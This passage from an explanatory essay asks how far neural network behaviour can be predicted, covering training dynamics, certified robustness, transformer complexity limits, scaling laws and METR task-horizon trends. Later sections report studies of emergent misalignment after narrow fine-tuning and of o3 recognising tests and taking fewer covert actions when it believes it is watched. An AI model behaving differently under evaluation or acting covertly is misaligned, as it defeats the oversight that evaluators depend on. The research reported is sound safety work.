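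A conserved quantity can also affect the speed of learning without affecting the function the network computes. Some networks rescale the signal entering each neuron to a standard size, so multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same positive number doesn't change the output. Gradient flow keeps the sum of the squares of these weights constant, and a larger sum makes the neuron learn more slowly, because doubling the weights halves the slope of the loss. Tanaka and Kunin discuss this case in *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) and stress that a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of the learning process.

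These results show that conserved quantities have some bearing on a network's behaviour, contrary to the strongest reading of Bushnaq's argument. They support using the quantities to choose starting weights. But to predict the finished network from them, someone would also need to know the starting function, the data and the training method, and work out the path that training takes. Exact solutions for that path exist only for very simple networks.

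### Training time and new inputs

The engineer's energy balance holds at 1,000 bar, the condition she wants to predict. The conservation laws of gradient flow, however, hold while training changes the weights. When the trained network is used, the input changes but the weights don't, so every quantity calculated from the weights is constant, whether or not gradient flow conserves it.

A conservation law of training is more like a rule about how a steelworks makes its steel. It may help predict what kind of steel comes out, but a bridge designer needs to know how that steel responds to a load. Similarly, someone relying on a finished network needs a statement that holds for fixed weights across a range of inputs. For example, with weights (2, 2), the one-neuron ReLU network gives outputs between 0 and 40 for all inputs from 0 to 10. With weights (3, 3), the upper limit is 90. These bounds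 follow from the slope and can't be determined from Q, which is zero in both cases.

In a very small network, a law of training can imply a bound of this kind. Suppose the one-neuron ReLU network starts at (1, 2), so that Q is −3. Under gradient flow, w₂² always equals w₁² + 3, so w₂ can never reach zero or change sign. The output therefore can't be negative for any input, whatever the training data. But a second neuron with a negative outgoing weight would remove this guarantee, and a single large training step could carry w₂ past zero. Anyone who has the finished weights can also check the sign of w₂ directly, without knowing how training kept it positive.

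## Bounding a trained network's outputs for every input

The output limits for the one-neuron network hold for inputs that nobody has tried, and researchers can prove similar limits for much larger networks. These limits are more useful for prediction when they rule out more outputs.

### Symmetry built into the network

A function f is equivariant under rotation if rotating its input rotates its output by the same angle, so f(Rx) = R f(x) for every rotation R and every input x. Designers can build a network that satisfies this whatever its weights. For example, the network could take an arrow x in a plane and return s(|x|)x, where s is a learned function of the arrow's length. Rotating the arrow doesn't change its length, so the output rotates by the same angle.

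Suppose this network predicts the force on a particle at position x, measured from a fixed electric charge. The true force, h, is also equivariant. The training data include only particles within 10 degrees of due north of the charge. For any rotation R,

|f(Rx) − h(Rx)| = |R(f(x) − h(x))| = |f(x) − h(x)|,

because rotating an arrow does not change its length. The error for a particle due east of the charge is therefore exactly the error for one at the same distance due north.

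This equation only connects positions at the same distance from the charge. If all the training positions were 1 to 2 metres away, the data don't constrain s at 3 metres. The predicted force there still has to point directly towards or away from the charge, but it could have any strength.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The equivariant network learned from a narrow range of orientations and was equally accurate at all the others, while an ordinary network fitted that range and did worse outside it. But the equivariant network's accuracy was mediocre at every orientation. Its squared error in two dimensions was 0.26, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

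The derivation also requires the true relation to have the symmetry, which no network design can ensure. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) tested networks on actions missing from their training data. On images of three-dimensional blocks, a fully equivariant network did worse than one with a more flexible first stage, apparently because the pixel symmetry built into it was inaccurate, as turning a solid object does not change its image in the same way as turning the image itself.

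Approximate symmetry gives no firm guarantee either. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023), an approximately equivariant network learned to break its symmetry on medical images whose orientation supposedly doesn't matter, and its performance improved.

### Limits on sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|

holds for every pair of inputs. If L is 2 and the output at a tested input is 7, the output must be between 5 and 9 for every input within a distance of 1.

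The bound gets weaker further from the measured point. At 300 K, the density of nitrogen never rises by more than about 0.041 moles per litre for each extra bar. From her measurement at 100 bar, the engineer could therefore have concluded that the density at 1,000 bar was between zero and about 41 moles per litre. That range includes the true value of 20.4, but also the ideal-gas law's wrong prediction of 40.1.

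Lipschitz bounds are more useful for small changes to the input of a classifier, a network that scores each possible label and picks the highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the label cannot change until the input has moved by at least m/(√2 L), where m is the gap between the two highest scores. Anyone who knows L can calculate this distance, called a certificate, from one run of the network.

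Finding L is harder. Each layer can magnify a change by at most its own Lipschitz constant, so L is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. ReLU has a constant of 1. Forty layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a bound of 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470. With a score gap of 2, the certificate would cover only changes smaller than 0.001.

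The true value of L may be much lower, because the product is calculated as if every layer stretched the same direction as the one before. Suppose each odd-numbered layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1.2 and divides the second by 1.2, and each even-numbered layer does the reverse. Each consecutive pair of layers cancels out, so the forty layers return the input unchanged and L is 1, but the product is still 1,470. Exact checks exist for ReLU networks, but Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can become impractically slow as networks grow.

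Designers can avoid the looseness by making the layers preserve lengths, so that the product itself is 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) did this in *LipNeXt* with image classifiers of one and two billion parameters, which seem to be the largest networks with certificates of this kind. They trained two versions of the larger one on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

| Size of change certified | Correct labels | Correct and certified |
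| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, so a change of size 1 could alter each value by about 0.26% of its range. Sliding the picture sideways by one pixel might alter a typical value by 5% of its range, a change of size 19 or so. The certificates therefore rule out errors caused by faint noise but don't cover a photograph taken from a slightly different angle.

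These certificates also show only that a label is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently wrong about a photograph, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for all similar ones. Large language models are harder to certify in this way because they use attention. Hu and colleagues left attention out of their design because they lacked a straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant.

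### Limits on what one pass can compute

Other results establish limits on the problems a network can solve. Most large language models are transformers, networks with attention layers that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each forward pass, one run through all the layers, produces one new token. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer input gets more parallel computation but no more successive stages.

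*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that circuits of fixed depth can simulate a transformer's forward pass, assuming that the transformer stores each number with a precision proportional to the logarithm of the input length n and that its other components need little memory. The circuits consist of threshold gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are 1, and the number of gates grows only as a power of n. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, so a transformer that meets these assumptions cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰.

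Suppose a transformer is given a list of n rearrangements of five cups and must give their final order. Following the moves one at a time takes n successive steps. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), researchers widely conjecture that this problem is outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal describe can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. Under similar conjectures, Merrill and Sabharwal show that these transformers also cannot, in general, solve systems of linear equations or decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

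These conjectures remain unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n). *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites more recent limits, which Chen and colleagues proved without any such conjecture. The assumption about precision matters less, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical levels.

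A more serious limitation is that the result concerns inputs of unlimited length. Combining the moves of the cups in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, reduces 1,024 moves to one in ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve problems of this type if the number of layers grows as the logarithm of the input length. A model with dozens of layers might therefore handle any list a user is likely to give it.

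Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit further. A model that does this reads its own output back in, and each new token adds another forward pass. In the cup problem, it can write down the order after every move. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show how much the number of steps matters:

- If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of n, the model gains little.
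- If it grows in proportion to n, the model can solve any problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as following the cups.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The second and third results assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling signals. Most current language models write out intermediate steps, so the one-pass limit is weak evidence about what they can do when allowed to write those steps.

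Even for a single pass, the limit implies only that the transformer will get some long lists of moves wrong, not which ones or what it will answer. These results also don't exclude the many undesirable rules that are easy to compute, such as giving a false answer whenever the input contains a certain word.

### Proofs about a particular trained network

Researchers can prove more if they use the network's actual weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run every network on all of them, and they found an average accuracy of 99.92%. They then used how the networks work to look for proofs that required less computation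 than checking every input.

The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so if the input is 57, 58, 59 and 60, the 60 gets about 71% of the attention. Gross and colleagues used the network's structure to prove that if it is correct on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the inputs that mix them, so a proof needs to check only the simpler inputs. Proofs that use more of the mechanism and replace parts of the calculation with worst-case estimates take even less computation.

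| Method of proof | Accuracy guaranteed (average) | Arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second method takes about four million times less computation than the first and leaves fewer than 5% of inputs unproved. Its guarantee concerns correct answers and covers the whole range of inputs, unlike the certificates for photographs. The 95.3% figure assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so someone whose inputs fall mostly among the unproved ones can't rely on it.

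Gross and colleagues ran into much the same problem that arises with the product of layer constants. To shorten a proof, they replaced some matrices with simple approximations and bounded the errors. The errors looked like noise, and because the researchers didn't know how they combined, they had to assume the worst case. When they approximated four matrices separately before multiplying them, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up in practice.

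Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as rotations, and got tighter bounds from a better explanation of how the networks work. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a type of layer that earlier studies of modular addition had left unexplained.

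In all this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of the original network as a combination of recurring features. The paper derives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof and tests it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The recipe gave informative bounds within individual layers, but the errors were too large to give informative bounds for the whole model.

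### Guaranteed-safe designs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in an AI system's safety, which is much stronger evidence than they have to provide now. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as critical. The paper's designs have three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model.

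The model of the world is necessary because a network's inputs and outputs alone don't determine whether harm occurs. Suppose a network reads a level sensor and controls the valve that fills a water tank. Opening the valve is harmless when the tank is half empty but causes a flood when it is full. If the sensor sticks, the network can receive the same reading and give the same command in both cases. The method of Gross and colleagues can prove bounds on any aspect of performance that can be formally specified, but a specification written only in terms of readings and commands cannot express "causes no flood".

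A critic can object that the proof then depends on the model of the world, which is usually harder to get right than the proof. If the model omits an important process, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. The "unknown unknowns" in a composite model are the same problem. It is especially serious for a system that gives people advice, since the model would have to cover everything they might do with the advice.

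One reply is that the model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 litres and the pipe delivers at most 2 litres a second. A separate switch measures the water every minute and shuts the valve if there are more than 880 litres. At most 120 litres can enter before the next measurement, so by conservation of mass the tank cannot overflow whatever the network does, and the designer doesn't need to prove anything about the network. The deliberately high reaction rate in LA-602 was a similar cautious assumption.

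This works well for the tank because a conservation law and the size of the pipe rule out most of what could go wrong. Nobody has a comparable law for how people respond to a system's advice. Allowing for every possible response in the model would probably mean forbidding almost all advice, and excluding any response requires evidence that it won't occur.

Another reply is that people can inspect an explicit model and test its parts separately. If a system with a valid proof causes harm, investigators know to look for the error in the model or the specification, much as the engineer could trace her error to the equation of state. But they may find it only after the harm. The guarantee for the tank assumes that the switch measures the water correctly and that no other pipe fills the tank, and somebody has to check both.

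## Using measured regularities of neural networks to extrapolate

Proofs cover few of the networks people use, so developers usually predict what a larger or newer model will do by extending a measured trend. Engineers similarly rely on measured constitutive relations, such as the stiffness of steel. Oliver and colleagues' procedure suggests three questions for deciding whether a neural network trend deserves similar trust. Do researchers know its state variables, the quantities that determine the outcome, as strain and temperature do for steel? Do they know its local range? When the trend fits the data badly, do they know why?

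### Fitting a scaling law

A language model's test loss measures how badly it predicts text outside its training data. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.92 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−2.92), or about 5%.

A scaling law relates this loss to the size of the training run, often as

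L(C) = E + A C^(−α).

Here C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and A and α are fitted constants. Similar formulas use the number of parameters or the amount of data. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the part of the loss above E by the same factor.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and measures losses of 4.00, 3.40 and 2.92. The loss falls by 0.60 and then by 0.48, so the factor for each tenfold increase in computation is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. That makes α about 0.097, A = 0.60/(1 − 0.8) = 3.0 and E = 1.0. For a run of a million units, the formula predicts a loss of 1.0 + 3.0 × 0.8⁶ = 1.79. The table shows how small changes to the fit affect this forecast.

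| Fit | Loss at 1,000 units | Loss at 1,000,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As measured | 2.54 | 1.79 |
| Last loss 2.90 instead of 2.92 | 2.48 | 1.61 |
| Last loss 2.94 instead of 2.92 | 2.59 | 1.95 |
| No floor (E = 0) | 2.49 | 1.56 |

An error of 0.02 in one measurement changes the forecast by about 0.05 at ten times the largest test and by about 0.17 at 10,000 times. The curve with no floor passes within 0.02 of all three measurements, but its forecast for the largest run lies outside the range of the other three forecasts. Developers can reduce the measurement error by fitting many more runs, but they still have to choose a formula.

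### How well loss extrapolates

Kaplan and colleagues made the best-known early fits in 2020 and recommended using most of any extra computation for larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of data should grow in proportion to the model's size. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which meant that the 2020 fits had not accounted for the schedule's effect on the loss.

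Forecasts can be accurate when developers hold such choices fixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began but published it only after training had ended.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that computation, data and model size predict the final loss within a family of similar designs. Nobody knows why the relation is a power law or what sets the exponent, which may depend on the design and the training method as well as the data. A new design therefore needs new measurements, as a new alloy does.

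For a fixed design and training method, then, researchers know the main state variables. Staying within the range where the relation was measured is a bigger problem. A designer can make a bridge much larger without stretching the steel any further, but a developer who trains with 10,000 times more computation has to extend the scaling law by the same factor. The engineer with the nitrogen cylinder has the same problem. If the loss departs from the curve, researchers also have no accepted mechanism to help explain why.

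### From loss to tasks

Developers usually care less about loss than about whether a model can do a particular task, so they need a second relation, between loss and task performance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation for only 18 of them. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse as the loss improved, or was too noisy to show a trend.

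The success rate on a task can jump suddenly even when each step improves gradually. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps in a row. As the chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Scoring each step separately would show the gradual improvement, but Lourie and colleagues cite other jumps that remain when researchers change the measure.

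The relation also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a question-answering test. RedPajama seemed the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. In another comparison, performance on a common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

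*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99%, versus 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and the method also worked on unfamiliar model families. These results suggest that the average loss leaves out useful information. But the predictor is itself a fitted network, so the same three questions apply to it.

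Researchers therefore do not have a complete list of state variables for task performance. Two models with the same average loss can differ on the few tokens that matter for a task, and the test's format also affects the score. The cause of a poor fit is sometimes clear, as in the ten-step example, but there is no general way to tell in advance which tasks will scale smoothly.

### Task length as a law without a mechanism

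METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress against the calendar. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that take people between a second and 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to do most of them and recorded how long the successful attempts took. For each AI model they then fitted

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

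where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task and β sets how quickly success falls with length. The fitted h, called the time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty and has nothing to do with how long the model works.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues extended this line and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, they could reach it in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work, and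 the error bars include neither.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks and calculated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days for the same period, so some of the apparent speed came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

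In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a doubling time of 207 days predicts about 10 hours for September 2026, and one of 89 days predicts about 94 hours. A working week of 40 hours lies between them and implies a doubling time of about 113 days. The exponential form has therefore held up better than either estimate of its rate, although the tasks changed over the period.

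*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines one proposed mechanism, that AI models fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would take on the task. If so, success rates would fall exponentially with task length, and the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found it to be a quarter to a sixth. METR also reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. With one constant failure rate, it should have succeeded some of the time on nearly all of them, so a task's difficulty for a model evidently depends on more than how long it takes a human.

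*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found another sign of this by estimating task difficulty from the models' own successes and failures. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' horizons passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was.

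The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a post for METR (2026), one of the original authors notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal OpenAI and Google data show much shorter horizons on real research work, and that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implied.

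The date is a poor state variable because it stands in for computation, data, training methods and whatever else developers changed. One of these influences may now depend on the models themselves. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in development. It called the estimates very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. But if the estimates are roughly right, the doubling time can change as models improve, and a line fitted to past dates will not predict by how much.

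### Theories of wide networks

Physicists could trust the fluid equations further beyond tested conditions once they had derived them from the motion of molecules. Several groups hope to find similar derivations for the regularities of neural networks.

Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, working with Boris Hanin, developed an effective theory of deep networks in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022). It treats a network with infinitely many neurons per layer as the starting point and adds corrections in powers of the depth divided by the width. A network with no ReLUs and random starting weights shows why this ratio matters. In a layer n neurons wide, the squared length of the signal changes by a random factor with an average of 1 and a variance of 2/n. After D such layers, the variance of the combined factor is

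(1 + 2/n)^D − 1,

which is close to 2D/n when that number is small. For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation is 14% of the average. For 100 layers of 100 neurons it is 250%, and an expansion in D/n is useless.

The theory predicts the spread of outputs across networks with different random starting weights, before and after training. It mainly covers simple stacks of layers, and the expansion needs adjusting for networks with skip connections, which include nearly all large language models.

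Related work on network width has passed a harder test. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists derived rules for changing the step size and starting weights with width so that a very wide network still learns new internal features. Under these rules, the best step size stays nearly the same as the network gets wider, so developers can find it on a small model. Yang and colleagues (2022) tuned a model with 40 million parameters and successfully used the settings on one with 6.7 billion. Researchers know that width is the state variable here, and the derivation explains its effect. But the derivation strictly applies only to infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes. The rules also predict only which settings train a network well, not what the network will do.

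### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how much of the weight space around a solution gives nearly the same loss. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, 2025).

In the one-neuron ReLU network, suppose again that the best slope is 6. All pairs of positive weights with w₁w₂ = 6 fit the data equally well, and the loss rises only as the weights move off this curve. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If only one pair were best, the region would be a small oval with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Unlike the conserved quantity Q, λ has the same value everywhere along the curve.

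The coefficient predicts which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner keeps all possible weights in play and gives more probability to those that explain the data better. With n training examples, it prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the solution's average loss. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but a coefficient lower by 5. The learner prefers this simpler solution until 0.001n exceeds 5 ln n, at about 55,000 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one.

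This could matter for new inputs, because two solutions that fit the training data equally well may behave differently elsewhere. *Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient λ to measure which of several equally good solutions the learner favours. But λ measures a solution's complexity, not its behaviour, so a researcher would also have to know what the competing solutions do.

Developers also train networks by gradient descent, while *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that Bayesian learning is the best understood case. Its estimates of the coefficient were accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the correct values are known from theory. Much less is certain for ordinary networks. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper limits on the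 coefficient for solutions that an earlier formula did not cover. The paper also mentions work that used a refined version of the coefficient to track how attention heads in language models specialize during training.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that such results are the beginnings of a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that would play the role mechanics plays in physics. They want it to predict coarse quantities such as test loss, the curvature of the loss and overall properties of the weights. They also list similarities between the internal representations of different networks as possible cases of universality, but acknowledge that the similarities depend on how researchers measure them.

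Their strongest examples come from small or simplified networks, and they cannot yet derive some results, including scaling laws, which describe the largest models. They also expect a mechanics of learning to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from researchers who study the mechanisms inside particular networks. Even if this theory succeeds, it would therefore not be enough to predict whether a model will give honest advice.

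### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, such as recommending dangerous actions or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

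Other kinds of narrow training have similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

These results count against treating a network like a bridge. Replacing one steel beam affects the others only through the forces between them, which the designer can calculate. In a network, the same weights help produce answers on many subjects, and no known equivalent of the balance of forces limits how far a change made for one subject spreads to another. Betley and colleagues' comparison also shows that the flawed code was not the only state variable, because the result also depended on the reason for requesting it.

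The spread has some regularity. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicts how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. This activity is promising evidence because a developer could measure it before that training.

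In the Llama experiment, the researchers also extracted a direction associated with honesty from the original model's internal activity. Pushing the retrained model's activity along that direction raised its honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, and roughly halved its misaligned answers. The direction therefore kept much of its effect through the training, which makes it a better candidate than the conserved quantities of gradient flow for something fixed that affects behaviour. But more than 20% of the answers were still misaligned, and a result for one direction in one model doesn't show how widely it holds.

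### When a model recognizes a test

Steel responds to a given strain in the same way in a laboratory and in a bridge, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because it can sometimes detect from its input that it is being tested.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a restriction. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it described the situation as a test and more common if it didn't. The researchers therefore could not rule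 out that recognizing tests caused some of the improvement.

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests as tests and never acts covertly in them, but acts covertly in 2% of the others. Testers would measure a rate of 0.4%. If the model never mistook real work for a test, it would act covertly in 2% of its real work, five times the measured rate. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

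Researchers know one cause of the misfit here, unlike for most of the other regularities. They can vary how realistic the tests are and see whether the rate changes, as the third modeller did with the mass on the spring. To correct the result, they also need to know how often the model recognizes a test, and its written reasoning may not mention every case. Until they can measure this, they do not know whether ordinary use lies within the tested range, even if the requests match those in the tests word for word.

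## Predicting what a strong optimizer achieves without predicting its actions

Someone may be able to predict what a model will achieve without being able to predict what it will do next. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a passenger being driven to the airport, who may not be able to guess the turns but can still be confident about where the car will end up.

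His main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player guessing Kasparov's next move can only choose the best move she can find. She would do the same for a lesser grandmaster, so in any given position she guesses the same move for both. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't improve her predictions of single moves, but it does lead her to expect him to win. If she guesses one move in three correctly, her chance of predicting 40 in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁹, but she can still be fairly sure of the result.

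A strong optimizer, such as Kasparov at chess, reliably achieves outcomes that rank high by some objective, by means an observer may not foresee. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the observer's situation *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more intelligent, the observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew it would steer towards winning positions.

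A pinball also reaches the bottom by an unpredictable path. But a reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to work out where the ball ends up, while the weak player can't work out the result of a game from her probabilities for Kasparov's moves alone. If she simulated a game by drawing his moves from those probabilities, the simulated Kasparov would play about as badly as she does. To predict the result, she also has to know that he is trying to win.

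### What a chess rating predicts

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns this kind of expectation into a number. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, or 0.99.

The formula also predicts results between players who have never met. Each 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. If Anna is rated 400 points above Ben and Ben 400 above Carla, Anna's expected score against Carla is 0.99. This is an extrapolation, and it assumes that strength is a single quantity whose differences can be added.

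After each game, the rating system adjusts a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a typical factor of 10, a favourite with an expected score of 0.91 gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. If the formula is accurate, these changes average zero. Very large gaps are hard to measure directly, because one more point in 100 games, from 98 to 99, raises the implied gap from 676 rating points to 798.

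The prediction also requires that both players want to win and that the rules are the same as in the recorded games. If someone has paid Anna to lose, her rating still measures how easily she could win, but the forecast is wrong because winning is not her objective.

### Outcomes without a chooser

Physicists make predictions of the same form about systems that have no aims. Take two sealed flasks of helium, each containing 10²² atoms, which touch so that heat can pass between them. Nobody can predict the individual collisions. But the number of ways in which N atoms can share an energy E grows as E^(3N/2). If one flask holds a fraction x of the total energy, the number of arrangements for the pair is therefore proportional to

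[x(1 − x)]^(3N/2).

This is largest at x = ½, where the two flasks have the same temperature. A split of 50.1% to 49.9% has fewer arrangements than an even split by a factor with about 26 quadrillion digits, so nobody will ever see one arise by chance. Physicists can find the equilibrium by maximizing entropy, the logarithm of the number of arrangements, while holding the total energy fixed. The constraint comes from conservation of energy, and the objective comes from counting arrangements and assuming that all those with the same energy are equally likely.

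The process also has to be able to reach the maximum. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to observe.

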